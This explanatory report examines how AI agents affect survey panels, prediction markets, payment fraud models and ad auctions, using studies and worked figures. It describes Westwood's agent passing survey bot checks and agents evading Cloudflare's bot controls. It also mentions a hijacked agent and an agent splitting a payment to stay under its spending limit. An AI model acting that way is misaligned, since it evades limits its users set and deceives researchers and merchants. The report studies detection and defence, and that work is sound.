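Li and colleagues advise sites to detect agents and exclude them from both training and evaluation. This makes sense for a forum or a music service, but a shop that did it would discard purchases that real customers wanted and kept. The shop would do better to drop the agents' clicks and keep their completed orders. Even imperfect detection helps. In the example of the two items, if agents make 3% of visits and the site recognises nine in ten of them, the estimated relevance of item 10 falls from 32%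 to about 5%. That is still more than double the true figure, but item 1 is safely ahead again.

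## Surveys and prediction markets as inputs to forecasts

People produce clicks and plays while doing something else, but forecasters also pay people directly for information. A shoe company has no sales data for a new design, so it may pay members of an online panel to say whether they would buy a pair. Pollsters use panels in the same way to find out how people plan to vote. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket instead reward people for predicting events correctly. If a contract pays $1 when a candidate wins and sells for 60 cents, traders put the candidate's chance at about 60%.

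A survey panel's exposure to AI answers depends on how its members join. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, whereas the organisers of a probability panel pick home addresses at random and write to the residents. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* compares what a cheat could earn from each. Five false accounts on an opt-in panel, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, would bring in $30,000 a month, while a member of Pew's own probability panel who let AI answer would make about $22.

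### An AI respondent that passes the checks

Much of the alarm about AI answers to surveys comes from *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in PNAS. Westwood built an agent that fills in online questionnaires as an invented person with an age, education, income, state and party. The agent sent each question to OpenAI's o4-mini with this profile and all the earlier answers, which kept the answers consistent. For example, an 88-year-old character had three children but reported spending no time at children's sports matches.

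Westwood gave an AI agent 20 questions that survey firms use to catch careless people and simple bots, and repeated each one 300 times. The agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Adding one instruction to favour a party changed its answers about candidates and presidential approval, but not the party it claimed to support.

A very small number of false answers could reverse a close poll. Westwood found that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents, between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. In a poll of 1,600 people, a two-point lead is 32 people, so 33 extra answers for the trailing candidate would put that candidate ahead.

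AI answers that nobody has told to favour a party can also move a poll. Suppose agents give 5% of a poll's 1,600 answers, or 80 of them. The formula for average error in a mixed population works for a lead too:

published lead = 0.95 × (lead among people) + 0.05 × (lead among agents).

Without a partisan instruction, Westwood's agent chose the Democrat for president in 2028 in 56.3% of trials and the Republican in 38.3%, a Democratic lead of 18 points. If the Democrat leads by two points among human respondents, a poll in which 5% of respondents are such agents would show a lead of 2.8 points (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 18).

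| What the agents do | Published lead if the Democrat leads by 2 among people | Published lead if the Republican leads by 2 among people |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as people do | Democrat by 2.0 | Republican by 2.0 |
| Follow no partisan instruction | Democrat by 2.8 | Republican by 1.0 |
| Favour the Republicans | Republican by 2.8 | Republican by 6.6 |
| Favour the Democrats | Democrat by 6.8 | Democrat by 3.0 |

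An error of 0.8 points would go unnoticed in a single poll of this size, because chance alone can move the lead by nearly five points either way. Averaging ten polls cuts that margin to about 1.5 points but does not reduce the 0.8-point error if all ten contain the same agents. The example assumes that pollsters do not remove any of the agents or correct for them, and another language model might have a different bias.

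### How many answers come from AI

Pollsters have found far less AI in their panels than this example assumes. In *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?*, Martherus searched a month of interviews by the polling company Morning Consult in 2025 for signs of OpenAI's Operator. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later comparison of 13 providers, paid for by the recruitment platform Prolific.

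Both searches could miss a person who consults a chatbot on one or two questions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed such use directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked 408 Prolific members who used ChatGPT every week for their chat histories and matched these to the 712,930 survey submissions the members had made since December 2022.

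Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave respondents from seven platforms a questionnaire with hidden tests for AI. They also gave it to 211 people in person, which showed how often humans fail these tests.

| Study | Answers checked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martherus | One month of Morning Consult interviews | Signs of Operator | 0.01% |
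| Retraction Watch, on the Prolific study | About 4,800 responses from 12 providers | Probable chatbot or bot | Under 1% |
| Retraction Watch, on the Prolific study | 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk | Probable chatbot or bot | About 16% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 712,930 Prolific submissions | ChatGPT supplied or shaped an answer | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 211 people tested in person | Failed at least one AI test | 2.4% |
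| Zhang and colleagues | 200 Prolific members | Failed at least one AI test | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 Mechanical Turk workers | Failed at least one AI test | 41% |

The choice of platform matters most here. Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did far worse than the rest in both comparisons, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The 41% is also an upper estimate of the share of AI agents, because people who look up answers or paste in text can fail the tests too. The Prolific study found that the flagged responses were much worse than those chatbots gave to the same survey, so many probably came from old-fashioned scripts.

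Some studies give much higher estimates for Prolific. In a pilot reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. People copy and paste for many reasons, and they are more likely to use AI for a written answer than for a rating scale, so the figure is a poor guide to surveys in general.

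Even the 1% from Sehgal and colleagues is a share of assisted submissions, which is not quite the same as a share of replaced answers. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the member exchanged only one message with ChatGPT. The help was concentrated, with 5% of members accounting for 64% of it. About 55% of assisted submissions included help with a question about the member's own attitudes, preferences or evaluations, which a chatbot cannot know. Researchers still paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and whose instructions clearly banned AI.

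The estimate could be too low, because three quarters of the members also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since the study covered only weekly ChatGPT users. The rate did not rise detectably over more than three years.

A small share of AI answers changes results only slightly if the answers are merely uninformative. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% AI assistance reduced the measured effect of an experiment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. The formula for a mixed population gives the same figure if the assisted answers show no effect, since 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. At 1% assistance, the measured effect would be 0.396.

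AI-generated responses distort the results of some survey questions much more than others. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, with higher numbers meaning more ethical. Mechanical Turk workers gave an average rating of 2.33, and people tested in person gave 0.86. Removing the responses that had failed the AI tests lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. A forecaster using the raw data would have overestimated how ethical Mechanical Turk workers consider the practice.

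### What the panel companies say

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's agent only completed surveys that someone had sent it to. To damage a real poll, they argue, it would also have to join a panel, build a believable history and go unnoticed while the panel company compared its behaviour across many surveys. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, adds that Westwood never compared the agent's answers with those of real people. Gordon, who led the 13-provider study and is one of Rothschild's co-authors, works for Prolific, which Rothschild used to advise.

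Each side complains that it cannot check the other's work. Rothschild and colleagues point out that Westwood has not released the agent's code, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that outside researchers cannot test Prolific's detector.

The tests by Zhang and colleagues partly settle the dispute in the companies' favour. They caught every agent that ran without human help, including six that independent experts had designed to escape detection but had built without seeing the questionnaire. The only agent that escaped every time had a designer who knew all the tests. It cost $6.23 to run for each survey it completed, and each survey paid $1.

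A cost of $6.23 per answer would deter someone who wanted to earn money, but not someone who wanted to change a poll, because the 33 answers that reverse a two-point lead would cost about $206. The obstacle would be getting 33 accounts into the sample, which is harder on a panel that verifies its members than on one that accepts anyone.

For now, people who answer carelessly or dishonestly are a larger problem than AI on many opt-in panels. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed a Pew survey of 11,114 Americans taken just after the 2024 election. Mercer sorted most of the written answers with OpenAI's GPT-4o and counted 1% as probably AI-written, though this may have missed subtler ones. But 18% of respondents claimed to have done something almost impossible, such as visiting the International Space Station.

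In one survey, removing bad answers made the estimate of the vote worse. Before any filtering, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, and Trump's true share was two points higher. Three filters produced Harris leads of three, six and seven points. Harris voters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, but most of the bogus respondents claimed to have voted for Trump, which had hidden the imbalance. A forecaster who had learned to correct a panel's unfiltered polls would therefore need a new correction after the panel improved its filter.

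### Who is trading in prediction markets

*Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of the increase on Kalshi and Polymarket to sports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls the spread of prediction market data the biggest new influence on how campaigns are viewed. It notes that on the day before Michigan's primary, Kalshi gave one candidate a 97% chance of winning, which is different from an estimate of the candidate's support among voters.

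Polymarket's trades are public, but it is hard to establish how much of this trading bots do, because the address of a wallet (an account) does not reveal whether a person or a program placed its orders. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) counts $28.41 billion of trading by 2.39 million wallets between January 2024 and March 2026. However, *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

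Inferring traders' intentions from prices is no easier. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) tested two standard methods from financial markets for identifying whether the buyer or the seller started a trade, and both were right about half the time. They identified the buyer too often when a contract was cheap and too rarely when it was expensive. A forecaster who used them to measure how eager people were to back a candidate would learn little, whether or not bots were trading.

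*OpenMarket* (2026), a study of Polymarket contracts on cryptocurrency prices, found a typical spread (the gap between the best prices to buy and to sell) of one cent. The market's probabilities were more accurate when the spread was that narrow (average squared error of about 0.162) than when it was wider (0.185). Competition among trading bots could narrow spreads, but so could heavy trading by people, and some events are easier to price. To isolate the bots' effect, a researcher would have to identify them and compare similar contracts with few and many bots.

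### Better prices, less human opinion

AI traders could well make prices more accurate, because AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The gap was similarly small in the separate spring 2026 contest, but about 20 points a year before that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that, on a separate test, AI has probably caught up with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

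Suppose that a market's price is the average of its traders' estimates, weighted by the money each puts in. People think a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, AI agents estimate 50%, and the best possible estimate is 52%. With only people trading, the price is 60 cents. If agents supply 80% of the money, the price is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52 cents. That matches the best possible estimate, but a campaign that used the price to gauge people's confidence in the candidate would get a figure eight points too low.

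The agents have made the market better at predicting whether the candidate will win, but a worse record of how people's expectations change after a debate. Skill at predicting events does not guarantee skill at measuring people, or the reverse. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that AI-simulated survey respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

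Combining the best guess about each person can give a poor picture of a population. If 30% of people like vanilla ice cream best and no other flavour reaches 30%, "vanilla" is the best guess for any one stranger, but a thousand such guesses would suggest that everyone prefers vanilla. Similarly, when Martherus had the AI agent Operator complete a survey 100 times, it named plain vanilla or chocolate as its favourite ice cream flavour 96% of the time.

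Some researchers want to use AI openly in surveys. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked 1,201 people about joining a panel in which AI would answer part of the questionnaire for them, and 69% said they were somewhat or very likely to take part. Labelled AI answers are easier to handle than hidden ones, because a researcher can compare them with the person's own answers or leave them out.

A market made up entirely of excellent AI forecasters would still need measurements of people, because election forecasts rely partly on polls. If agents shifted every poll by 0.8 points in the same direction, AI traders relying on them would probably misjudge the race in that direction too. The polls and the market would then appear to confirm each other, and the error might not show until the vote count.

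## Fraud detection when the customer is a machine

A bank or shop that suspects a program is making a payment has seconds to accept or refuse it, and a wrong refusal may lose a customer, whereas a pollster loses little by discarding an answer that a chatbot may have written. For years, automation was a good reason to refuse a payment.

### What fraud models read

Besides payments, banks and shops screen logins, estimating the chance that the person entering a password isn't the account's owner. Login and payment models both compare the current session with past behaviour, using several kinds of information:

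- **Device:** operating system, browser, screen size, installed fonts and time zone, which in combination can single out one computer.
- **Location:** where the connection comes from, and whether that is a home or a data centre.
- **Speed:** how quickly pages, login attempts and payments follow one another.
- **Hand movements:** the path of the mouse, the rhythm of typing and the way the page scrolls.
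- **Spending history:** Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, uses the amount compared with earlier spending, the hour, the time since the last payment, and the customer's history with that shop and that type of shop.

Automation used to be a sign of fraud because thieves needed it and customers didn't. A thief with 10,000 stolen passwords has to find out which still work, and testing them by hand would take weeks, whereas someone buying a pair of shoes had no reason to write a program. Harmless bots, such as search crawlers, rarely log in or pay.

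AI agents disturb these signals in different ways. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Manus, an agent that runs on a remote computer, usually reported a Linux machine set to Coordinated Universal Time with no installed fonts. A customer of an Ohio bank who used it would seem to have switched to an unfamiliar computer in another time zone and to be sharing it with other Manus users. Claude for Chrome works inside the customer's own browser, so the device and location look familiar but the hand movements do not. Spending history can also mislead if an agent responds to a price drop by buying at 3 a.m. from a shop its owner has never used.

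### How a good rule goes bad

Suppose that programs run 10,000 of a shop's sessions in a month, and 9,000 of those belong to thieves. If the shop blocks all automated sessions, 90% of the sessions it blocks belong to thieves and 1,000 belong to genuine customers. Later, more customers start using agents, and automated sessions rise to 100,000 a month, while thieves still account for 9,000. Now only 9% of the blocked sessions belong to thieves, and 91,000 belong to genuine customers. The rule still stops every automated thief, so a manager who tracked only the share of fraud caught would not notice the change.

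To see when the shop should drop the rule, suppose every automated session is an attempt to buy a $100 pair of shoes that costs the shop $60. Blocking a thief saves the shop $60, and blocking a customer loses it $40 of profit.

| Customers' automated sessions | Thieves' automated sessions | Blocks that are right | Effect of blocking on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% | +$500,000 |
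| 13,500 | 9,000 | 40% | 0 |
| 91,000 | 9,000 | 9% | −$3,100,000 |

The rule stops saving money when customers' agents reach 13,500 sessions, or 1.35% of the total, so agents can make it harmful while they are still a small minority. Their numbers can also grow quickly. The British retailer John Lewis said in September 2026 that AI agents' share of searches had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News. Agents' share of purchases is probably much smaller.

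Refitting the model may not correct a rule that wrongly blocks automated sessions. A blocked payment produces neither a chargeback nor a satisfied customer, so the shop never learns whether the block was right. If it records every block as a fraud prevented, refitting will reinforce the wrong ones. To find out, the shop could let through a random 1% of the sessions it would have blocked. This would admit 100 sessions at a net loss of about $5,000 if 90% of automated sessions are fraudulent, or 1,000 sessions at a profit of about $31,000 if 9% are. Even 100 sessions are enough to distinguish between these two fraud rates.

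### Telling agents from people and older bots

If a shop could recognise customers' agents, it could allow them and still block thieves' scripts. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents and 546 sessions from students. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of each group it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.82 using only device features and 0.9994 using only behaviour.

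The agents did not move the mouse between clicks, which was one of the clearest signals. They also scrolled in jumps. Those that typed averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keys, while people typed much more slowly and less regularly.

These scores fell when the classifier was trained on two of the three tasks and tested on the third. F1 from behaviour alone dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding device features brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents ran on only a few computers, which probably made their devices easier to recognise than they would be on a real site.

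A classifier with a perfect score in such a test could still mislabel nearly 3% of people, because the test includes only about 109 student sessions, a fifth of the total. On Packer's sites, agents were about one in 300 visitors after he removed other bots, so a detector that mislabelled 1% of people would flag about three people for every agent.

Detectors also need time to observe a visitor. *Whose Agent Are You?* reports 100% accuracy in separating six agents, people and ordinary crawlers by combining network signals with behaviour, but an F1 of just over 0.6 after three requests to the site. A payment model can usually use data from the whole visit, but a login model may have to classify the visitor on the first page.

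In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested the older approach, in which a detector distinguishes only between humans and bots. They trained four detectors on those two categories, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude used a browser for tasks such as filling in forms, searching and logging in.

| Type of detector | Agent sessions classed as human | Agent sessions classed as bot |
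|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| Transformer network (SAINT) | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 0% | 100% |

The researchers aim to detect agents, so they count sessions classed as human as failures. A shop that blocks bots has more reason to worry about the sessions classed as bots, because Claude was doing ordinary tasks and the shop would have refused between 61% and 100% of Claude's visits, depending on its detector.

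After training on a third category, "agent", three types of detector found every agent in all 30 runs of this test. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, so the detectors might have learned to recognise a different task. But they found every agent even when the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the task, such as typing and scrolling. The bots were synthetic, however, and Claude was the only agent tested.

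The signs that identified Claude came from the software it used to control the browser, not from a language model's pauses while reasoning. The detectors therefore recognise a tool that thieves and honest customers can both use. Knowing that a session belongs to an agent is a reason to judge it by different standards, but it doesn't show whether the cardholder sent the agent. Agent makers can also change how their programs behave, so these error rates are unlikely to last.

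Commercial products may do worse than the laboratory classifiers. Wang and colleagues switched on both of Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Only Manus failed. Cloudflare lists it as a verified bot and probably blocked it because it identifies itself. If sites block only the agents that identify themselves, agent companies have little reason to make their agents do so.

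### When a thief takes over an honest agent

Little public data exists on real payments by agents, so Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, simulated them. The simulation started from 1.3 million artificial card payments. It added 1,422 agents, each with an identity, a spending limit and a set of permitted purchases, and then introduced five kinds of attack.

The system rejected every payment that broke an explicit rule about what the agent could buy or how much authority it had. It did worse when an attacker had taken over a legitimate agent, because the identity and permissions were genuine. It detected 72% of those payments and approved 27%.

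The system sent only 1.03% of legitimate payments to review or rejection, but fraud made up less than 0.6% of the payments tested. The published rates imply that the system held up about 3,630 payments, of which roughly 2,660, or nearly three in four, were legitimate.

The rate for real agents could be higher, because the simulation assigned agents to payments that the dataset's makers had designed to look like people's. Its honest agents therefore had human habits, and it can't show how the model would treat an agent that shops at night or splits one order among four sellers.

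### Genuine sellers that overcharge

Card fraud models look for a dishonest buyer. When the buyer is an agent that pays without asking anyone, a dishonest seller can also exploit it. *Agentic Commerce Bench*, by Srivastava and Paul (2026) of the company Gordon AI, tests whether detectors catch this kind of fraud. It covers agents that buy small online services through x402, a protocol in which the agent pays before it receives anything and can't reverse the payment.

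The benchmark simulates twenty kinds of fraud, using prices from 1,647 real service listings and failure rates from 1,068 real payments. In six of the twenty, the seller is who it claims to be, so it passes every identity check. It might charge more than it quoted, add an invented fee, or cause the agent to pay again.

Srivastava and Paul set their detectors to flag at most 10% of honest sessions, and the actual rate was 6.5%. At that setting, eight of the twenty kinds of fraud were no more likely to be flagged than honest trade. The detectors caught only 3% of cases in which a seller charged 15% to 70% above its quoted price. Among honest purchases, 14.6% also cost over 15% more than the quote. Catching more of the overcharging would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases.

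Detection worked better on clearly defined patterns, such as paying twice for one request. The rate for each kind of fraud is based on about 30 sessions, so it could be off by 19 percentage points.

A widely used scanner for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) scored zero on all four kinds of fraud that leave traces in an agent's reasoning, though it worked properly on an actual jailbreak. An agent that plans to split a payment into three to stay under its limit hasn't been jailbroken, so there was no jailbreak for the scanner to detect.

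Human review costs too much to make the detectors worthwhile when payments are this small. The median payment was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assume that each human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running the detectors on the test traffic would have cost $138, including $123 for review, to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents a review, the system would have cost 1.3 times the value of the payments it protected.

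| Median payment | Cost of running the detectors, as a multiple of the payments protected |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5.00 | 0.22 |

The problem disappears at ordinary retail prices, so it has little bearing on agents that buy goods such as shoes. It also depends on a narrow sample, because one of only six agents made 82% of the real payments used to calculate the median. For tiny payments, the researchers suggest reviewing an agent's whole record. A thousand payments of $0.007 add up to $7, so one $1 review of them all would cost about 14% of the total.

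### Signed identity and spending limits

Payment companies and web engineers want honest agents to identify themselves, so that shops don't have to infer who they are from mouse movements. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent creates two matching digital keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs part of each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows which company's agent made the request, but not whether a customer asked for the purchase.

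Payment systems add a separate record of what the customer authorised. A customer might authorise one pair of running shoes for up to $120, to be bought by Friday. The seller and the bank could then compare the order with the authorisation, and a hijacked agent that tried to buy a $500 gift card would fail the check. Mastercard's version, Verifiable Intent, lets the parties check a transaction's details to prevent fraud or settle a dispute while sharing as little data as possible. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* describes a payment token that Stripe developed alongside a protocol it created with OpenAI. The token hides the customer's card details.

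Signatures help the shop only if most honest agents use them. In the earlier example, 91,000 genuine customers and 9,000 thieves used automation. Suppose the shop accepts signed agents and blocks all other automation, and no thief can obtain a signature. If 80% of the genuine agents sign, the shop blocks 18,200 genuine customers along with the 9,000 thieves. Only 33% of its blocks are then correct, below the 40% needed for blocking to be profitable. If 90% sign, about half are correct. The shop gains from the rule only once about 85% of genuine agents sign.

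Adoption of Web Bot Auth was far from complete when Wang and colleagues did their study. They name four of the seven agents they studied (Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern) as examples of products that did not take part in the scheme. Participation is voluntary, and agents that take part can choose which requests to sign.

An opinion article in American Banker lists Visa, Mastercard, Google, OpenAI, FIS and PayPal among the companies that released agent-payment products or protocols within six months, but argues that work on identity lags behind. Visa and Mastercard are developing a shared "know-your-agent" protocol with Ant International (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). About two dozen firms have joined a group to standardise authorisation (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*).

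Banks are running trials too. Mastercard has completed a live agent payment in Europe with ING and the payment processor Worldline. East & Partners' *Agentic AI Pilots Shaping Practical Payments Framework* (2026) names ANZ, NAB and other Australian firms that have joined Visa's preparatory programme. But completing a pilot is much easier than covering most orders. Most agent orders on Forter's network still go through the pages that people use.

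Several problems would remain even if every agent signed. A seller could charge $115 for a $90 pair of shoes and stay within a customer's $120 limit. A thief who controls a customer's agent could spend up to the limit on permitted goods. The parties would still have to agree who pays for a mistake. In Kahn's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026), Courtney Robinson of the financial-data company Akoya called liability an unsolved question. American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce* explains that an extra party complicates decades-old liability rules.

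### What six banks asked for

Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published principles for shopping by AI agents in September 2026. According to Reuters, they warned that customers "are not sure whether they will be protected". The banks objected to agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and to agents that steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. They said the technology was advancing faster than standards and consumer protections. The banks may also have a commercial motive, since they lose business when an agent chooses a payment method that bypasses their cards.

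The banks propose that companies disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction. This would give fraud models the label that detectors now try to infer. The banks also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what the customer authorized, and what happened before and after the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

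Such a record would help with a kind of fraud that Srivastava and Paul expect to dominate wherever customers can reverse payments. A customer could let an agent buy something, then keep the purchase and claim that the agent acted without permission. Neither the shop nor the bank can currently disprove this, because nothing records the customer's instructions. The lack of a record also harms honest customers whose agents did exceed their instructions.

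The principles came late. Pizzolato (2026) points out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment and technology companies were already moving ahead.

### Orders refused by mistake

No bank, shop or payment company appears to have published how often it wrongly refuses agents' orders. Choudhary and colleagues' figures of 61% to 100% come from detectors trained in a laboratory and apply to web sessions, not payments. Ogunsusi's 1.03% comes from simulated payments. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between these figures.

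Some banks now refuse agents as a matter of policy. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with credit card details that its customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). This rule blocks honest agents along with those working for thieves. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that major American banks are also detecting and removing unauthorised outside agents from customers' accounts. These rules may be sensible while nobody knows who is liable, but they prevent the banks from learning which agents were harmless.

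Refusals also distort the measured share of payments made by agents, because the usual counts include only successful orders. Agents accounted for about $1 in every $2,000 of Stripe's Black Friday payments. If fraud filters had refused 40% of the money that agents tried to spend, and almost none of the money that people tried to spend, agents would have accounted for about $1 in every $1,200 of attempted payments. The agents whose payments succeeded would also be unrepresentative, because the filters would have let through those that looked least suspicious.

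The orders that succeed may also be easy cases because, Payments Dive reports, people use agent payments mainly for repeat and low-value purchases, mostly at large retailers, and for subscriptions and bills. A model based on spending history should accept a monthly order from a familiar shop whether a person or an agent places it. Its error rate could rise once customers let agents make large or unusual purchases.

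A shop could estimate how often it wrongly refuses agents' orders without waiting for an industry standard. After each refusal, it can check whether the same customer places the order by hand within a day or two and never disputes the charge. If 300 of 1,000 refusals end this way, at least about 30% of them were probably wrong. The true figure would be higher, because some wrongly refused customers would have bought elsewhere.

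## Ad auctions with automated clicks and automated bids

Search engines and online marketplaces auction the best places on a results page, and the winning advertiser usually pays for each click, so a shop may pay for an AI agent's visit before the agent reaches the checkout. Software now sets many of the bids, using predictions of how people will respond. Clicks by bots and agents make those predictions less accurate, and the bidding programs also react to one another.

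### One auction, step by step

Advertisers used to choose a bid for each group of keywords. With autobidding, an advertiser gives the software a goal and some limits, and the software calculates a bid for every search (*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a 2024 survey by Google researchers). A common instruction is a target cost per sale, which tells the software to get as many sales as possible while keeping the average ad cost per sale at or below, say, $25.

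Suppose someone searches for running shoes and two shops compete for one ad slot.

1. The platform predicts how likely the searcher is to click each ad. The figures are 5% for shop A and 6% for shop B.
2. The platform predicts how likely a person who clicks is to buy. The figures are 4% for A and 2% for B.
3. Each shop's software multiplies the predicted sale rate by the target cost. A has a target of $25 and bids $1.00 a click. B has a target of $40 and bids $0.80.
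4. The platform multiplies each bid by the predicted click rate. Showing A's ad is worth 5 cents and showing B's is worth 4.8 cents, so A wins.
5. If the searcher clicks, A pays. In a first-price auction it pays its own bid of $1.00. In a second-price auction it pays the lowest bid that would still have matched B, which is 4.8 / 5, or $0.96.

Real auctions do not all follow this pattern exactly. Amazon ranks ads by a combination of bid and relevance and charges according to the next-highest bid (Zhao and Berman, 2025, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*). Autobidders also scale all their bids up or down to keep the average cost on target.

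Steps 1 and 2 are models of human response. The advertiser in this example bids for sales but pays for clicks, an arrangement that *IC Mechanisms for Risk-Averse Advertisers in the Online Advertising System* (2024) calls optimised cost per click. If the predicted sale rate is too high, the advertiser pays for expected sales that never happen. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) notes that the platform often supplies the autobidders, the predictions they use and the auction rules. One faulty prediction model can therefore distort the bids of every shop that uses it.

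### What agents' clicks do to the cost of a sale

Suppose a click costs $1 and 4% of the people who click buy a pair of shoes. A sale then costs $1 / 0.04 = $25. Now suppose that 10 of every 100 charged clicks come from agents that never buy. The other 90 clicks produce 3.6 sales, so a sale costs $100 / 3.6 = $27.78. To get back to $25, the software cuts its bid to $0.90. In general, if agents make a share α of the charged clicks,

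cost per sale = price per click / (sale rate × (1 − α)).

| Agents' share of charged clicks | Cost of a sale at $1 a click | Bid that restores $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.35% | $25.09 | $0.997 |
| 5% | $26.32 | $0.95 |
| 10% | $27.78 | $0.90 |
| 40% | $41.67 | $0.60 |

In Packer's count, agents made up 0.35% of visitors after he removed other bots. Current estimates for bots and unwanted clicks of all kinds range from roughly 5% to 40%.

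The software can't tell who will click, so it bids $0.90 for human visitors too. A click from a person is still worth 0.04 × $25 = $1.00 to the shop, and a rival that bids $0.95 will now win some of those visitors. This does damage when the share of agent clicks differs between shops, or between searches that the prediction model treats as alike. If every shop had the same share, little would change, because they would all bid 10% less and the platform would collect $90 for 100 clicks, the same as it collected for 90 human clicks before.

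Some agents buy after clicking an ad. GPT-4o usually bought after clicking the text banner on the mock hotel site, so an agent's click can be worth far more than a person's.

Bots that fake a result push bids up. Suppose an insurer will pay $25 for each completed enquiry form, and 4% of people who click complete one. If 10 of 100 clicks come from bots that always submit the form, the insurer records 13.6 forms on average. The bidding software then bids $25 × 0.136 = $3.40 a click, and a genuine enquiry costs $340 / 3.6, or about $94. The higher bid also wins more traffic from wherever the bots came from, which pushes bids up further. eMarketer's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%* mentions an ad-buying platform where this process led to a fraud rate of 90%. The usual defence is to have the software aim for a result that is harder for bots to fake, such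 as a completed sale or an enquiry that a salesperson has checked.

### Who pays for an agent's click

"Invalid traffic" is the advertising industry's term for ad views and clicks that did not come from a real, interested person. It is "general" if it is easily recognised and "sophisticated" if it hides its nature. *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026) reports that HUMAN Security classes self-declared agents as general invalid traffic and undeclared agents as sophisticated. Integral Ad Science, another company that checks ad traffic, told Digiday that it classes declared agents as general "so advertisers do not pay" (*When bots look like buyers*).

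In its *Description of Methodology*, Google says it discards clicks from programs on an industry list of known robots and checks the rest for suspicious patterns. It estimates that about 80% of invalid clicks are general invalid traffic, and warns that nobody is likely to catch every invalid click. The filter normally works after the click without notifying the visitor, so a robot still reaches the advertiser's site even when the advertiser isn't charged.

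A declared agent's click should therefore be left out of both the bill and the campaign report. An undeclared agent working in its owner's browser may look like the owner, and the shop pays for its clicks unless some pattern reveals the agent. Google's *About invalid traffic* says that Google refunds invalid clicks identified after billing "when appropriate and possible", but leaves that month's campaign figures unchanged. In the shoe example, a late refund for all ten agent clicks would bring the true cost of a sale back to $25, but the ordinary report would still show $27.78. The shop would have to open a separate report to see the corrected figure.

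Partial filtering helps a good deal. If the platform recognises eight of the ten agent clicks in time, the shop pays for 92 clicks, each sale costs it $25.56 in clicks, and the bid falls only to about $0.98.

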